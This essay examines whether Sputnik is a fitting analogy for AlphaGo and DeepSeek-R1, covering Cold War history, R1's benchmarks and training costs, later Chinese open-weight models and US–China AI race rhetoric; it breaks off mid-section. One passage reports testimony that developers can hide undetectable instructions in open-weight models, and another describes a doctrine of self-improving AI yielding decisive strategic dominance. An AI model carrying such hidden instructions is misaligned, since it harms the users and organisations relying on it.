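# The "Sputnik moment" analogy and DeepSeek-R1

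## Sputnik, AlphaGo and the meaning of a Sputnik moment

A Sputnik moment is an event in which a rival's technological first surprises a nation, persuades it that it has fallen dangerously behind, and leads it to mobilize. The name comes from Sputnik 1, the satellite that the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. In artificial intelligence, commentators have used the phrase mainly for two events. The first is when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. The second is the January 2025 release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which the American investor Marc Andreessen called AI's Sputnik moment within days. DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It drew comparisons with American frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

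Whether the phrase "Sputnik moment" fits either event depends on what happened in 1957, and the historical record differs from popular memory in several important ways.

### The launches of 1957 and 1958

Sputnik grew out of the International Geophysical Year, in which nearly 70 countries jointly studied the Earth from July 1957 to December 1958. In October 1954, scientists meeting in Rome called for satellites to be launched as part of it. The White House announced plans for an American satellite in July 1955, and the Soviet Union announced its own soon afterwards.

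President Eisenhower's administration then had to choose a rocket. The Army proposed one that used its existing Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed Vanguard, which still had two stages under development and would be ready a year later than the Army's rocket. According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), a study in the CIA's journal, the administration chose Vanguard because it promised better instruments and because a separate satellite programme would neither slow the military's missile work nor expose it to the Soviets. Eisenhower also wanted to establish that satellites could pass over other countries' territory, a principle that future spy satellites would need.

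Sputnik 1 was an aluminium sphere that measured 22 inches across and weighed 183 pounds. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes and sent out a radio beep. The first satellite in the American Vanguard programme was to weigh 3.5 pounds. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. The White House invited the press to watch the American response, a Vanguard launch on 6 December. Roger Launius writes in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* that the rocket rose about three feet, shook briefly and disintegrated in flames.

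Wernher von Braun's Army team revived its rejected plan and put Explorer 1, the first American satellite, into orbit on 31 January 1958. A second Vanguard exploded five days later, and Vanguard's third attempt to reach orbit succeeded only on 17 March.

### Why a small satellite caused alarm

The satellite itself was harmless, but the rocket that launched it, the R-7, caused alarm because Soviet engineers had designed it as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The R-7 had made its first successful long-range flight on 21 August 1957. Five days later, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that missiles could now reach any part of the world. Members of Congress asked the CIA whether this was true, and the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. The Soviet Union then launched Sputnik, which anyone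 with a suitable radio could hear as it passed overhead.

A rocket that can lift 183 pounds into orbit is strong evidence of a powerful missile but much weaker evidence of a working arsenal, which also needs accurate guidance, warheads that survive re-entry, and many launch sites. Many Americans nevertheless took the launch as confirmation that the Soviets had an operational ICBM, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. The R-7 was far more successful as a space launcher than as a weapon. The Soviet Union only ever deployed four as weapons, according to a NASA history of the agency's origins, and soon withdrew them because they took too long to prepare for launch and were easy to destroy on the ground.

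### What Eisenhower knew, and the missile gap

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota." Few believed him, but American intelligence agencies had been telling him for two years that such a launch was coming. In December 1955 they estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they revised the date to 1957. In May 1957 the CIA's director briefed Eisenhower on activity at Tyuratam, the site from which Sputnik later flew, using evidence from the U-2, a spy plane that photographed Soviet territory from high altitude. Ryan and Keeley conclude that the launch did not surprise the government and was not an intelligence failure.

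The National Security Archive (2020), a research organization that publishes declassified documents, argues the opposite, that American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a warning. The CIA knew that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 and probably wanted to be first. It did not know the day, and on 30 September, four days before the launch, it circulated a report that gave the impression that nothing was imminent. In a review the following year, its analysts conceded that they had estimated that the Soviets could launch but had not predicted that they would. So the administration had only a general warning, and it had already decided that being second would not matter much. The CIA had repeatedly disputed that judgment. As early as 1954, Richard Bissell, a senior official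 at the agency, had urged that the United States go first for the sake of prestige.

Eisenhower also learned from the U-2 flights that the Soviets were not far ahead in developing ICBMs, but he could not say so without disclosing the flights. In November the CIA's director advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. He declined, so he had to defend his calm without citing the main evidence for it.

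Eisenhower's secret evidence, however, concerned how well the Soviets were developing a missile and gave little indication of how many they would build. That uncertainty allowed belief in a missile gap, a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles, to grow. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, traced that belief in a secret study of November 1968, later filed as the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In December 1957, with Sputnik fresh in mind, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered the estimate to 140–200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the number at 10–25, which Stoertz judged still somewhat high.

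In Stoertz's account of the error, the agencies could not watch the vast areas where missiles might stand, so analysts decided that a lack of evidence for deployment did not prove there was none. They then reasoned from what the Soviets seemed able to do and how valuable missiles would be to them. The space launches had shown that the rocket was powerful and reliable, but gave little hint that it would be awkward to produce and deploy in large numbers. Stoertz argues that the estimates contributed to the missile gap but did not cause it. His agency had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though he also calls the numbers gross overestimates.

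Outside government, critics of the administration compared the projected Soviet force with American plans, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellite, began to reduce the uncertainty in August 1960. Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, a year after Kennedy won the election.

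### How far the public panicked

Polls from the time suggest a milder reaction than Launius describes in the same essay, where he writes that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the American mood on 5 October. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, records a talk by Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had collected the polls a year after the launch. Gallup found that only about half of its respondents were surprised by Sputnik. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought it a blow to American prestige, and 60 percent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65 percent thought the country could put up a satellite of its own within 30 days, which was far from true. When the Opinion Research Corporation asked directly about the gap, 13 percent said the country had fallen dangerously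 behind, 36 percent said it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent said it was at least level.

Nearly half of that last sample therefore saw some kind of gap, but their answers did not show fear. Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it occurred in Washington. He described a cycle in which newspapers gave the satellite enormous coverage, politicians took the coverage as a measure of public feeling and responded with alarmed and contradictory statements, and the newspapers then reported those statements.

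Less than two weeks after the launch, however, the United States Information Agency, which tracked opinion for the government, wrote of near-hysteria at home that was unsettling friendly countries, according to NASA. But that analysis was informal, and it came from the part of the population that Michael thought most prone to exaggerate. Timing may also explain some of the difference. Launius later told Space.com, for its article *Sputnik Moments*, that concern did not fully develop until two months after the launch, when Sputnik 2 had flown and Vanguard had blown up: "three strikes, and you're out." Polls from the first weeks would have missed that later rise in concern.

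Democrats had good reason to keep public attention on Sputnik. Republicans had spent the early 1950s accusing them of being soft on communism, and they could now make the same accusation against a Republican administration. Senator Stuart Symington called for a special session of Congress and a "missile czar". The governor of Michigan published a poem about a golf-playing president asleep under a communist sky. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on 25 November at which the administration was blamed for underfunded and disorganized space programmes. Johnson's concern seems to have been both sincere and politically useful, and Launius allows for both.

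### What the United States built in response

The US government created two new agencies within a year of Sputnik. On 7 February 1958 the secretary of defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), now DARPA, to work first on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuels, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*. Eisenhower had resisted creating a new space agency, but he relented that same week and asked his science advisers for a plan. He signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October.

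The third measure concerned schools. In the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which became law on 2 September, Congress spoke of a "present emergency" and authorized the following sums:

- for low-interest loans to students, $47.5 million in the first year, rising to $90 million in the fourth;
- for equipment and minor building work in the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages, $70 million a year for four years;
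- for graduate students, 1,000 fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

Germaine Krettek's *A Report from Washington*, written for librarians that September, put the estimated cost of the whole programme at $887 million over four years. Initial funding was only $40 million, including $6 million for loans, enough for about eleven thousand students.

The act's two sponsors saw Sputnik partly as an opportunity to pass an education bill. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center reports that after the launch Stewart McClure, the clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, suggested promoting the bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and that the sponsors renamed it accordingly.

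### Five conditions

People who call something a Sputnik moment today usually mean a sequence with five parts. These parts can serve as conditions for checking a case, starting with Sputnik itself.

| Condition | What it requires | The United States in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| A first | A rival achieves something technological before anyone else | Met |
| A surprise | The nation did not expect it | Met for the press and about half the public; the government expected a launch but not the date |
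| A gap | People infer that the rival is dangerously ahead, and they are right | Met only in part |
| High stakes | Falling behind would threaten something vital, such as security | Met: the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead |
| A national mobilization | The nation responds with money, laws and institutions | Met: ARPA, NASA and the education act |

Sputnik itself does not fully meet the third condition. In 1957 the Soviet Union really was ahead in the weight it could put into orbit, and it had flown an ICBM over long range. But its lead in satellites owed a good deal to Eisenhower's choice of the slower rocket, and it had no lead in missiles ready to fire, which was the lead that frightened people most. Because the Soviet Union had a real and visible advantage in one area, people easily believed it had this one too. The condition still belongs in the definition because people who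 invoke Sputnik now are claiming that their country really has fallen behind. The events of 1957 are poor evidence that a spectacular first proves such a claim.

The fourth and fifth conditions take a somewhat different form in AI. The stakes people cite often include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive work. A country can mobilize by slowing its rival as well as by building at home. The clearest example is US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

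The phrase also both describes a shock and recommends a response. In 1957 the shock came first and the mobilization followed over the next year, so a historian can report both as facts. When someone announces a Sputnik moment in the week of the event, the fifth condition cannot yet have been met, so the announcement is a forecast or, more often, a request to mobilize in response.

That "therefore" holds only if the gap is real, the proposed spending or restriction can close it, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Eisenhower accepted that the Soviets had scored a psychological victory but still denied that the United States should have run its satellite programme as a race. Most historians think he was wrong about the politics, but that does not mean the shock itself settled how many missiles the country needed. The false missile gap also does not discredit every policy that followed.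 Loans for mathematics students, for example, might have been good policy even without Sputnik.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. It has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so researchers long regarded it as one of the hardest games for a computer. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean whom many considered the best player of the previous decade, by four games to one. In May 2017, in China, it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Less than two months later, on 20 July, the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), aims for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies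 by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion).

The claim that the Go defeats led to China's AI plan rests mainly on two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke to The New York Times. Quartz summarized them as saying that the defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions. Jeffrey Ding's University of Oxford study, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), cites the same newspaper for a stronger version, in which the professors called AlphaGo's mastery of the game a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Both accounts come from the same interviews, so they count as one source.

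The other source is Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing and who popularized the comparison in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol and that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. By Kai-Fu Lee's figures, Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, more than American investors did. He was there and had money in the sector, and his account is good evidence of the mood among entrepreneurs. The excerpt gives weaker evidence of the government's motives, because its argument rests mostly on the short interval between Ke Jie's defeat and the plan.

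That interval is a reason for doubt. The State Council had completed the text by 8 July, about six weeks after the match, and work on a plan that covers everything from basic theory to courts and national defence is unlikely to have begun in late May. Ding shows that much was already in place. The government had been funding frontier technologies through large national projects since a science plan of 2006. It launched "Internet Plus", an initiative to spread digital technology through the economy, in 2015, and tied AI to it in a programme for 2016–2018. A robotics plan followed in April 2016. In February 2017, three months before Ke Jie's match, "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" joined the list of national megaprojects, which brought substantial funding. Local governments were also acting. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan appeared. In Ding's view,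 the plan formalized a focus on AI that was already widely known.

Several of these measures came after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so they rule out the later Ke Jie match as the starting point but not the Lee match. Ding calls Lee's defeat one turning point in China's view of AI. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, had their biggest spike of 2016 right after that match, and in April Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command and decision-making. But Ding finds similar reactions to moves by the American government. The Chinese military increased its investment in AI after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014. Baidu searches jumped again in October 2016 when the Obama administration published the first of its reports on AI, which some analysts think the drafters of the Chinese plan had studied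 closely. The evidence shows at most that AlphaGo sped up and dramatized a policy already under way.

The AlphaGo episode, like Sputnik in 1957, only partly fits the five conditions, but it falls short on different ones. AlphaGo was a first, and it came as a surprise. Quartz notes that as recently as 2014, people had not expected such a result for another decade. The rival is harder to identify, because DeepMind was a British company with an American owner, it was playing a game, and its first famous opponent was Korean. The stakes were partly prestige. The authorities banned Chinese outlets from covering the Ke Jie match, and Ding suggests they may have feared for national pride. The military workshop points to a more practical worry.

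China in 2017 fits the part of the definition about a gap better than the United States did in 1957. The State Council wrote in the plan that China still lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Ding's index of national AI capability, which he describes as a rough first estimate, gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. Chinese officials who concluded from AlphaGo that their country was behind were right, although the match was only a small part of the evidence.

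The mobilization was less unified than the plan's language suggests. Fifteen government offices shared responsibility for carrying out the plan, and Ding describes ministries competing for authority over it. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Bingchun Meng (2023) drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She found that the state and international capital had come to talk about AI in much the same way, while the politics of AI unfolded unevenly in practice.

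In this first use of the analogy for AI, a Western achievement shocked China. AlphaGo, developed in London by an American-owned company, helped to justify a national programme in China, which people in Washington soon cited as a reason to treat China as a rival in AI.

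## Whether DeepSeek-R1 fits the analogy

The United States had its own shock in January 2025. DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou that started out in computer-driven trading, released R1 on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on global conflict, notes in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment* (2025) that nearly a week passed before Western media took much notice.

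Marc Andreessen posted "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" on Sunday 26 January, before the stock market reacted, according to the date on the copy of the post in Hetzner's *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (2025). By the morning of Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's App Store. Shares in Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, fell 17 percent that day. The company lost close to $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

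Andreessen has a financial interest in how people interpret such events. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and is a general partner there. Within the week, his colleague Alex Rampell used the Sputnik comparison to argue for open-source AI and light regulation in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025). In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025), the columnist Kenan Malik argues more broadly that the industry's business model depends on hype, which attracts investment and brings political influence. Malik does not single out Andreessen. Andreessen's interests may also conflict, because a cheap model hurts companies that sell expensive ones but helps start-ups that build products using AI models, and a venture firm can own shares in both.

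### R1 and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months before R1. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compared R1 with a December version of o1. The scores below are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
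| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but did worse in science and much worse in factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so differences of a point or less mean little. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the 24 January ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

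The training method was a more original contribution. DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had released in December, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, but no worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program scored each one for a correct final answer and the required format. The training algorithm then adjusted the model to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. With this training alone, accuracy on the AIME test rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added example solutions and further rounds of training to produce R1.

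Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said almost all later work of this kind in 2025 might owe something to R1. That counts against Malik's view that R1 was technically no advance. But R1 impressed the public by reasoning as well as o1, which had come out four months earlier, whereas Sputnik was the first satellite of any kind. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and methods, while the Soviet Union kept Sputnik's design secret.

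### Who was surprised

In December 2024, about a month before it released R1, DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which contained the low training cost that later alarmed investors and test results comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that his company noticed it at the time. He suspects that R1 drew much more attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the final answer.

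Investors and officials noticed much later. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's impact surprised Washington even though its research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he compares this to the surprise in 2023 when the Chinese company Huawei released a phone whose Chinese-made chip was more advanced than American officials had thought possible. He wanted the government to hire a team that could assess foreign models before they made headlines.

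The surprise was therefore real, but its cause was different from that in 1957. Eisenhower had secret evidence that he could not share. In 2025 anyone could download the evidence, but most of the people who were later alarmed had not looked at it. Many had also misjudged the American lead, which Goodrich says US companies had put at two years.

### The $6 million model

Much of the alarm came from a single number, the roughly $6 million that DeepSeek was said to have spent on a model as good as America's best. The calculation behind it is simple. DeepSeek counted the hours for which its chips ran and multiplied them by $2, an assumed price for renting one Nvidia H800 chip for an hour:

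- for V3, 2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million;
- for the additional training that produced R1, 147,000 chip-hours × $2 = $294,000.

The R1 figure became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The $6 million that people cited for R1 in January was thus the cost of V3. The V3 and R1 figures add up to about $5.9 million.

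That total covers the final training runs. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial experiments, and the R1 figure omits preparatory work on a smaller model. Neither sum includes salaries or chip purchases. Goodrich says that DeepSeek bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, and that some outside estimates that include engineering and other accumulated costs are closer to $100 million. Amodei cites reports, which he cannot confirm, that the company had 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. On that basis he concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

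The popular comparison was between DeepSeek's $6 million for one training run and American companies' total spending, which runs to billions. Amodei offers a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train", so V3 cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much.

He then argues that even this saving was ordinary. He guesses that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold each year as methods and chips improve. The comparable American models were somewhat less than a year older, so he would expect a new model of equal quality to cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judges V3 to be weaker than those models, which would halve the expected cost. Combining these reductions, he concludes that a training cost about eight times lower would have been "on trend". DeepSeek's $5.576 million fits that trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost no more than about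 $45 million to train.

Amodei does not give the exact cost of Sonnet, both of his factors are guesses, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. Fist, who does not run a competitor, also concludes that V3 was not far off the trend, but his figures support that conclusion less well. He estimates that equivalent American models cost about ten times as much eight months earlier. Like Amodei, he uses a fourfold annual decline, which accounts for a factor of only 2.5 over eight months. V3 would then have cost about a quarter of what the trend predicts, or half if one accepts Amodei's allowance for its lower quality. So DeepSeek was on the trend or moderately ahead of it. Amodei thinks it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

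Some researchers at OpenAI suspected that part of the savings came from training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training data came from the web and contained some text those models had written. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out the suspicion but noted that other laboratories had since obtained strong results with DeepSeek's method alone.

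### Whether the United States had fallen behind

A low price does not put China ahead, and Amodei, Fist and Goodrich did not think that China had overtaken the United States overall. Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, and Fist put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best. Goodrich estimated a smaller American lead of three to six months and thought the two countries might even be level in algorithms.

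Sputnik fed the false belief in a missile gap, whereas in January 2025 R1 helped to correct an overestimate of the American lead in AI. Analysts who reject the analogy mostly accept this. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan judges that R1 is not a Sputnik moment "yet" but agrees that the lead was smaller than people had assumed.

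DeepSeek also depended on American technology, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik with its own. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and that the US government barred from sale to China in October 2023. The model's basic design, the transformer, came from researchers at Google. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts adds that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could apply them with far more computing power. DeepSeek's founder has named access to chips as the company's biggest problem.

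Roberts reserves the term "Sputnik moment" for an event in which China surpasses American capabilities, and he describes two ways this could happen. Chinese researchers might succeed with a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, while American companies invested only in larger models. Or Chinese businesses might make better use of cheap AI, and Americans would realize only slowly that they had fallen behind. The second possibility would have no single day like the launch that made Sputnik memorable.

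### A military rocket and a free download

The rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was itself the threat, whereas R1 is a model that answers questions and writes code. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. American companies could study R1 and build on it, which they could not have done with a Soviet missile.

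Free distribution also carries risks. Fist warned Congress that a developer can hide instructions in a model and that nobody knows how to detect them reliably. A chatbot with hidden instructions can do limited harm, but he expected the danger to grow as organizations let AI models carry out tasks on their own. DeepSeek's app also suppressed information on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

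People who see the stakes as comparable to those of 1957 usually mean the stakes of later AI systems. Amodei expects AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything, and fears that China would use it militarily. If he is right, the stakes could be higher than they were with the R-7, but R1 itself posed little military danger and was only evidence about who might build such a system.

It is also unclear how involved the Chinese state was. Atalan thinks Beijing probably coordinated R1's release with model announcements by three other Chinese laboratories in the same weeks, though he offers only the timing as evidence. Goodrich describes DeepSeek as an outlier without strong government ties. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier on the day of the release, which at least shows that officials already knew of the company.

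Whether the remaining condition, mobilization, was met depends on what the U.S. government did in the following months, which is discussed later with the analogy's uses in policy.

### Bigger than Sputnik?

Some writers defend the comparison by arguing that R1 mattered more than the satellite did. Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, points out that in 1957 few people thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more technologically advanced than the American one. DeepSeek, a private company, succeeded cheaply in what he considers the most important technology for the future, despite years of American efforts to keep the best chips out of China. He sees this as better evidence of China's strength than Sputnik was of the Soviet Union's.

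Rampell agrees that the comparison probably understates the event. He writes that engineers need a year to build another rocket after one explodes, whereas software can reach billions of people at once. The space race was mainly about weapons, while AI could enter almost every kind of work and become the source of most of what people read.

Both make a reasonable case that R1 was important, but an event can be more important than Sputnik without resembling it. Rampell's point about software even counts against the resemblance, because if competitors can copy an advance within weeks, its inventor gains no lasting lead and a nation has less reason to fear that it has fallen behind.

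M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, offers a better defence in *DeepSought* (2026) by taking the comparison literally. The United States was close to reaching orbit in 1957 and might have got there first, so Sputnik spurred on a country that was nearly level with the Soviet Union. R1 did much the same for American AI companies. This reading fits the history well, but it removes most of the alarm that people usually intend by the phrase.

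Malik thinks the alarm had little to do with the technology. He argues that if researchers at an American university had built R1, people would have celebrated it without the global uproar, so the analogy reflects "American neuroses" more than it describes DeepSeek. The market fall suggests he is only partly right. Investors had reason to fear that cheaper training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and an American model with the same published costs would have raised the same worry.

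### The steam engine as a rival analogy

Rampell himself offers an alternative to the Sputnik analogy, the steam engine James Watt introduced in the late 1700s. It needed less coal for the same work, but coal consumption rose anyway because cheaper power made steam worth using for many new tasks. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If an engine halves the coal needed for each task, total consumption still grows as long as people want more than twice as many tasks done.

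If the comparison holds for R1, cheaper training would increase demand for chips, and Nvidia's investors misread the news. The comparison also changes the advice to governments, because Watt's engine benefited whoever found uses for it. A country would therefore gain most by spreading cheap AI through its economy, wherever the best model came from. Atalan, who also invokes the paradox, accordingly recommends support for everyday applications as well as for AGI. Roberts thinks China could pull ahead by a slow, practical route, which this advice would also address.

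On chips alone, later events fit the Watt analogy better than the Sputnik one. Microsoft and Meta kept to their investment plans. Nvidia's shares largely recovered within weeks, and it later became the first company worth $5 trillion. Spending on AI was already growing quickly, so the recovery does not show that cheaper training caused the extra demand. Cheaper training may still have contributed. Amodei argues that companies spend whatever they save on training more capable models, because those are worth so much more.

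### Later "DeepSeek moments"

A year after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had fallen out of the top 500 in the US App Store. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the response to R1 "a massive overreaction in the West". But the company's name became a term for similar events. *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, derives "DeepSeek moment" from "Sputnik moment" and uses it for cases where a Chinese team with limited resources builds a model good enough to upset accepted views of the gap with the United States. Its example, in June 2026, was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model ranked second in the world on Code Arena, where users compare models' code without knowing which model wrote it, and cost about a sixth as much as comparable American models.

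Another followed on 17 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Moonshot called it the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said its performance was close to that of Anthropic's Fable, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) describes it as comparable with leading American models on several critical tasks at a fraction of the cost. Liu (2026) reports in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that the release revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, but that analysts still expected demand for computing power to rise.

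People now use "DeepSeek moment" for a Chinese model that comes close to the frontier at a low price, which has become a regular event. They applied it to both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 within two months, although neither was ahead of the best American model. A model evidently doesn't have to achieve a first, or be much of a surprise, to be called one.

Estimates of the gap have changed little since R1. Hassabis put it at six months in January 2026, although Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, called the idea that China lagged a "fairy tale". Global Times reported in June 2026 that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also estimated about six months. At the start of December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind the strongest publicly available American models. These are rough judgements, and several come from people with a commercial interest,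 but they suggest that Chinese developers have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier for almost two years without overtaking it.

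## Whether the United States and China are in an AI race

A race needs at least two parties, a shared finish line, and a prize that only the winner gets. Two countries can compete closely without racing, just as carmakers compete year after year without a finish line, and the second-largest can still do very well. People use "the AI race" for three contests that differ on these points.

| Contest | Parties | Finish line | Prize for coming first |
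|---|---|---|---|
| Race between states to AGI | The US and Chinese governments | AGI, or the superhuman AI that might follow it | Lasting military and economic dominance |
| Race between companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | AGI for some, the next model release for others | Customers, investment and influence |
| Competition over adoption and export | Governments and companies in both countries | None | None for being first; gains depend on how widely AI spreads |

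The Sputnik analogy depends on there being a race between states. The call to mobilize makes sense only if the rival nation is pursuing the same goal and coming second would be dangerous. If the Chinese government mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI, a strong Chinese model is evidence that China has capable engineers, but not much evidence of who is winning a race to AGI.

### The prize for coming first

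American officials often describe AI as a winner-take-all race. In September 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters" (Elgan 2026, *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*).

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the reasoning behind such claims the dominance doctrine. The doctrine assumes that AI systems will take over most AI research, so that human researchers no longer limit the pace. The leader's better systems would then improve themselves faster than the rival's, and a small lead would grow. The leader would use these systems to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It could then stop every other AI programme by threat or force, a position called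 a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine also assumes that people can keep such systems under control.

Much depends on whether the lead grows. If both sides speed up equally, a follower who is six months behind stays six months behind, although far more can happen in those six months. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the United States would probably not have a monopoly for long, because Chinese laboratories could follow closely, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Those who think a lead would be decisive can answer that a few months might be enough. Nobody can yet settle this, but if two governments both believed in a decisive lead, they could still race for it even if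 it were impossible.

### How the idea spread in Washington

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, traces the American belief in a race. It draws on a forthcoming paper that Liu wrote with Coleman Snell, Shakeel Hashim and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk.

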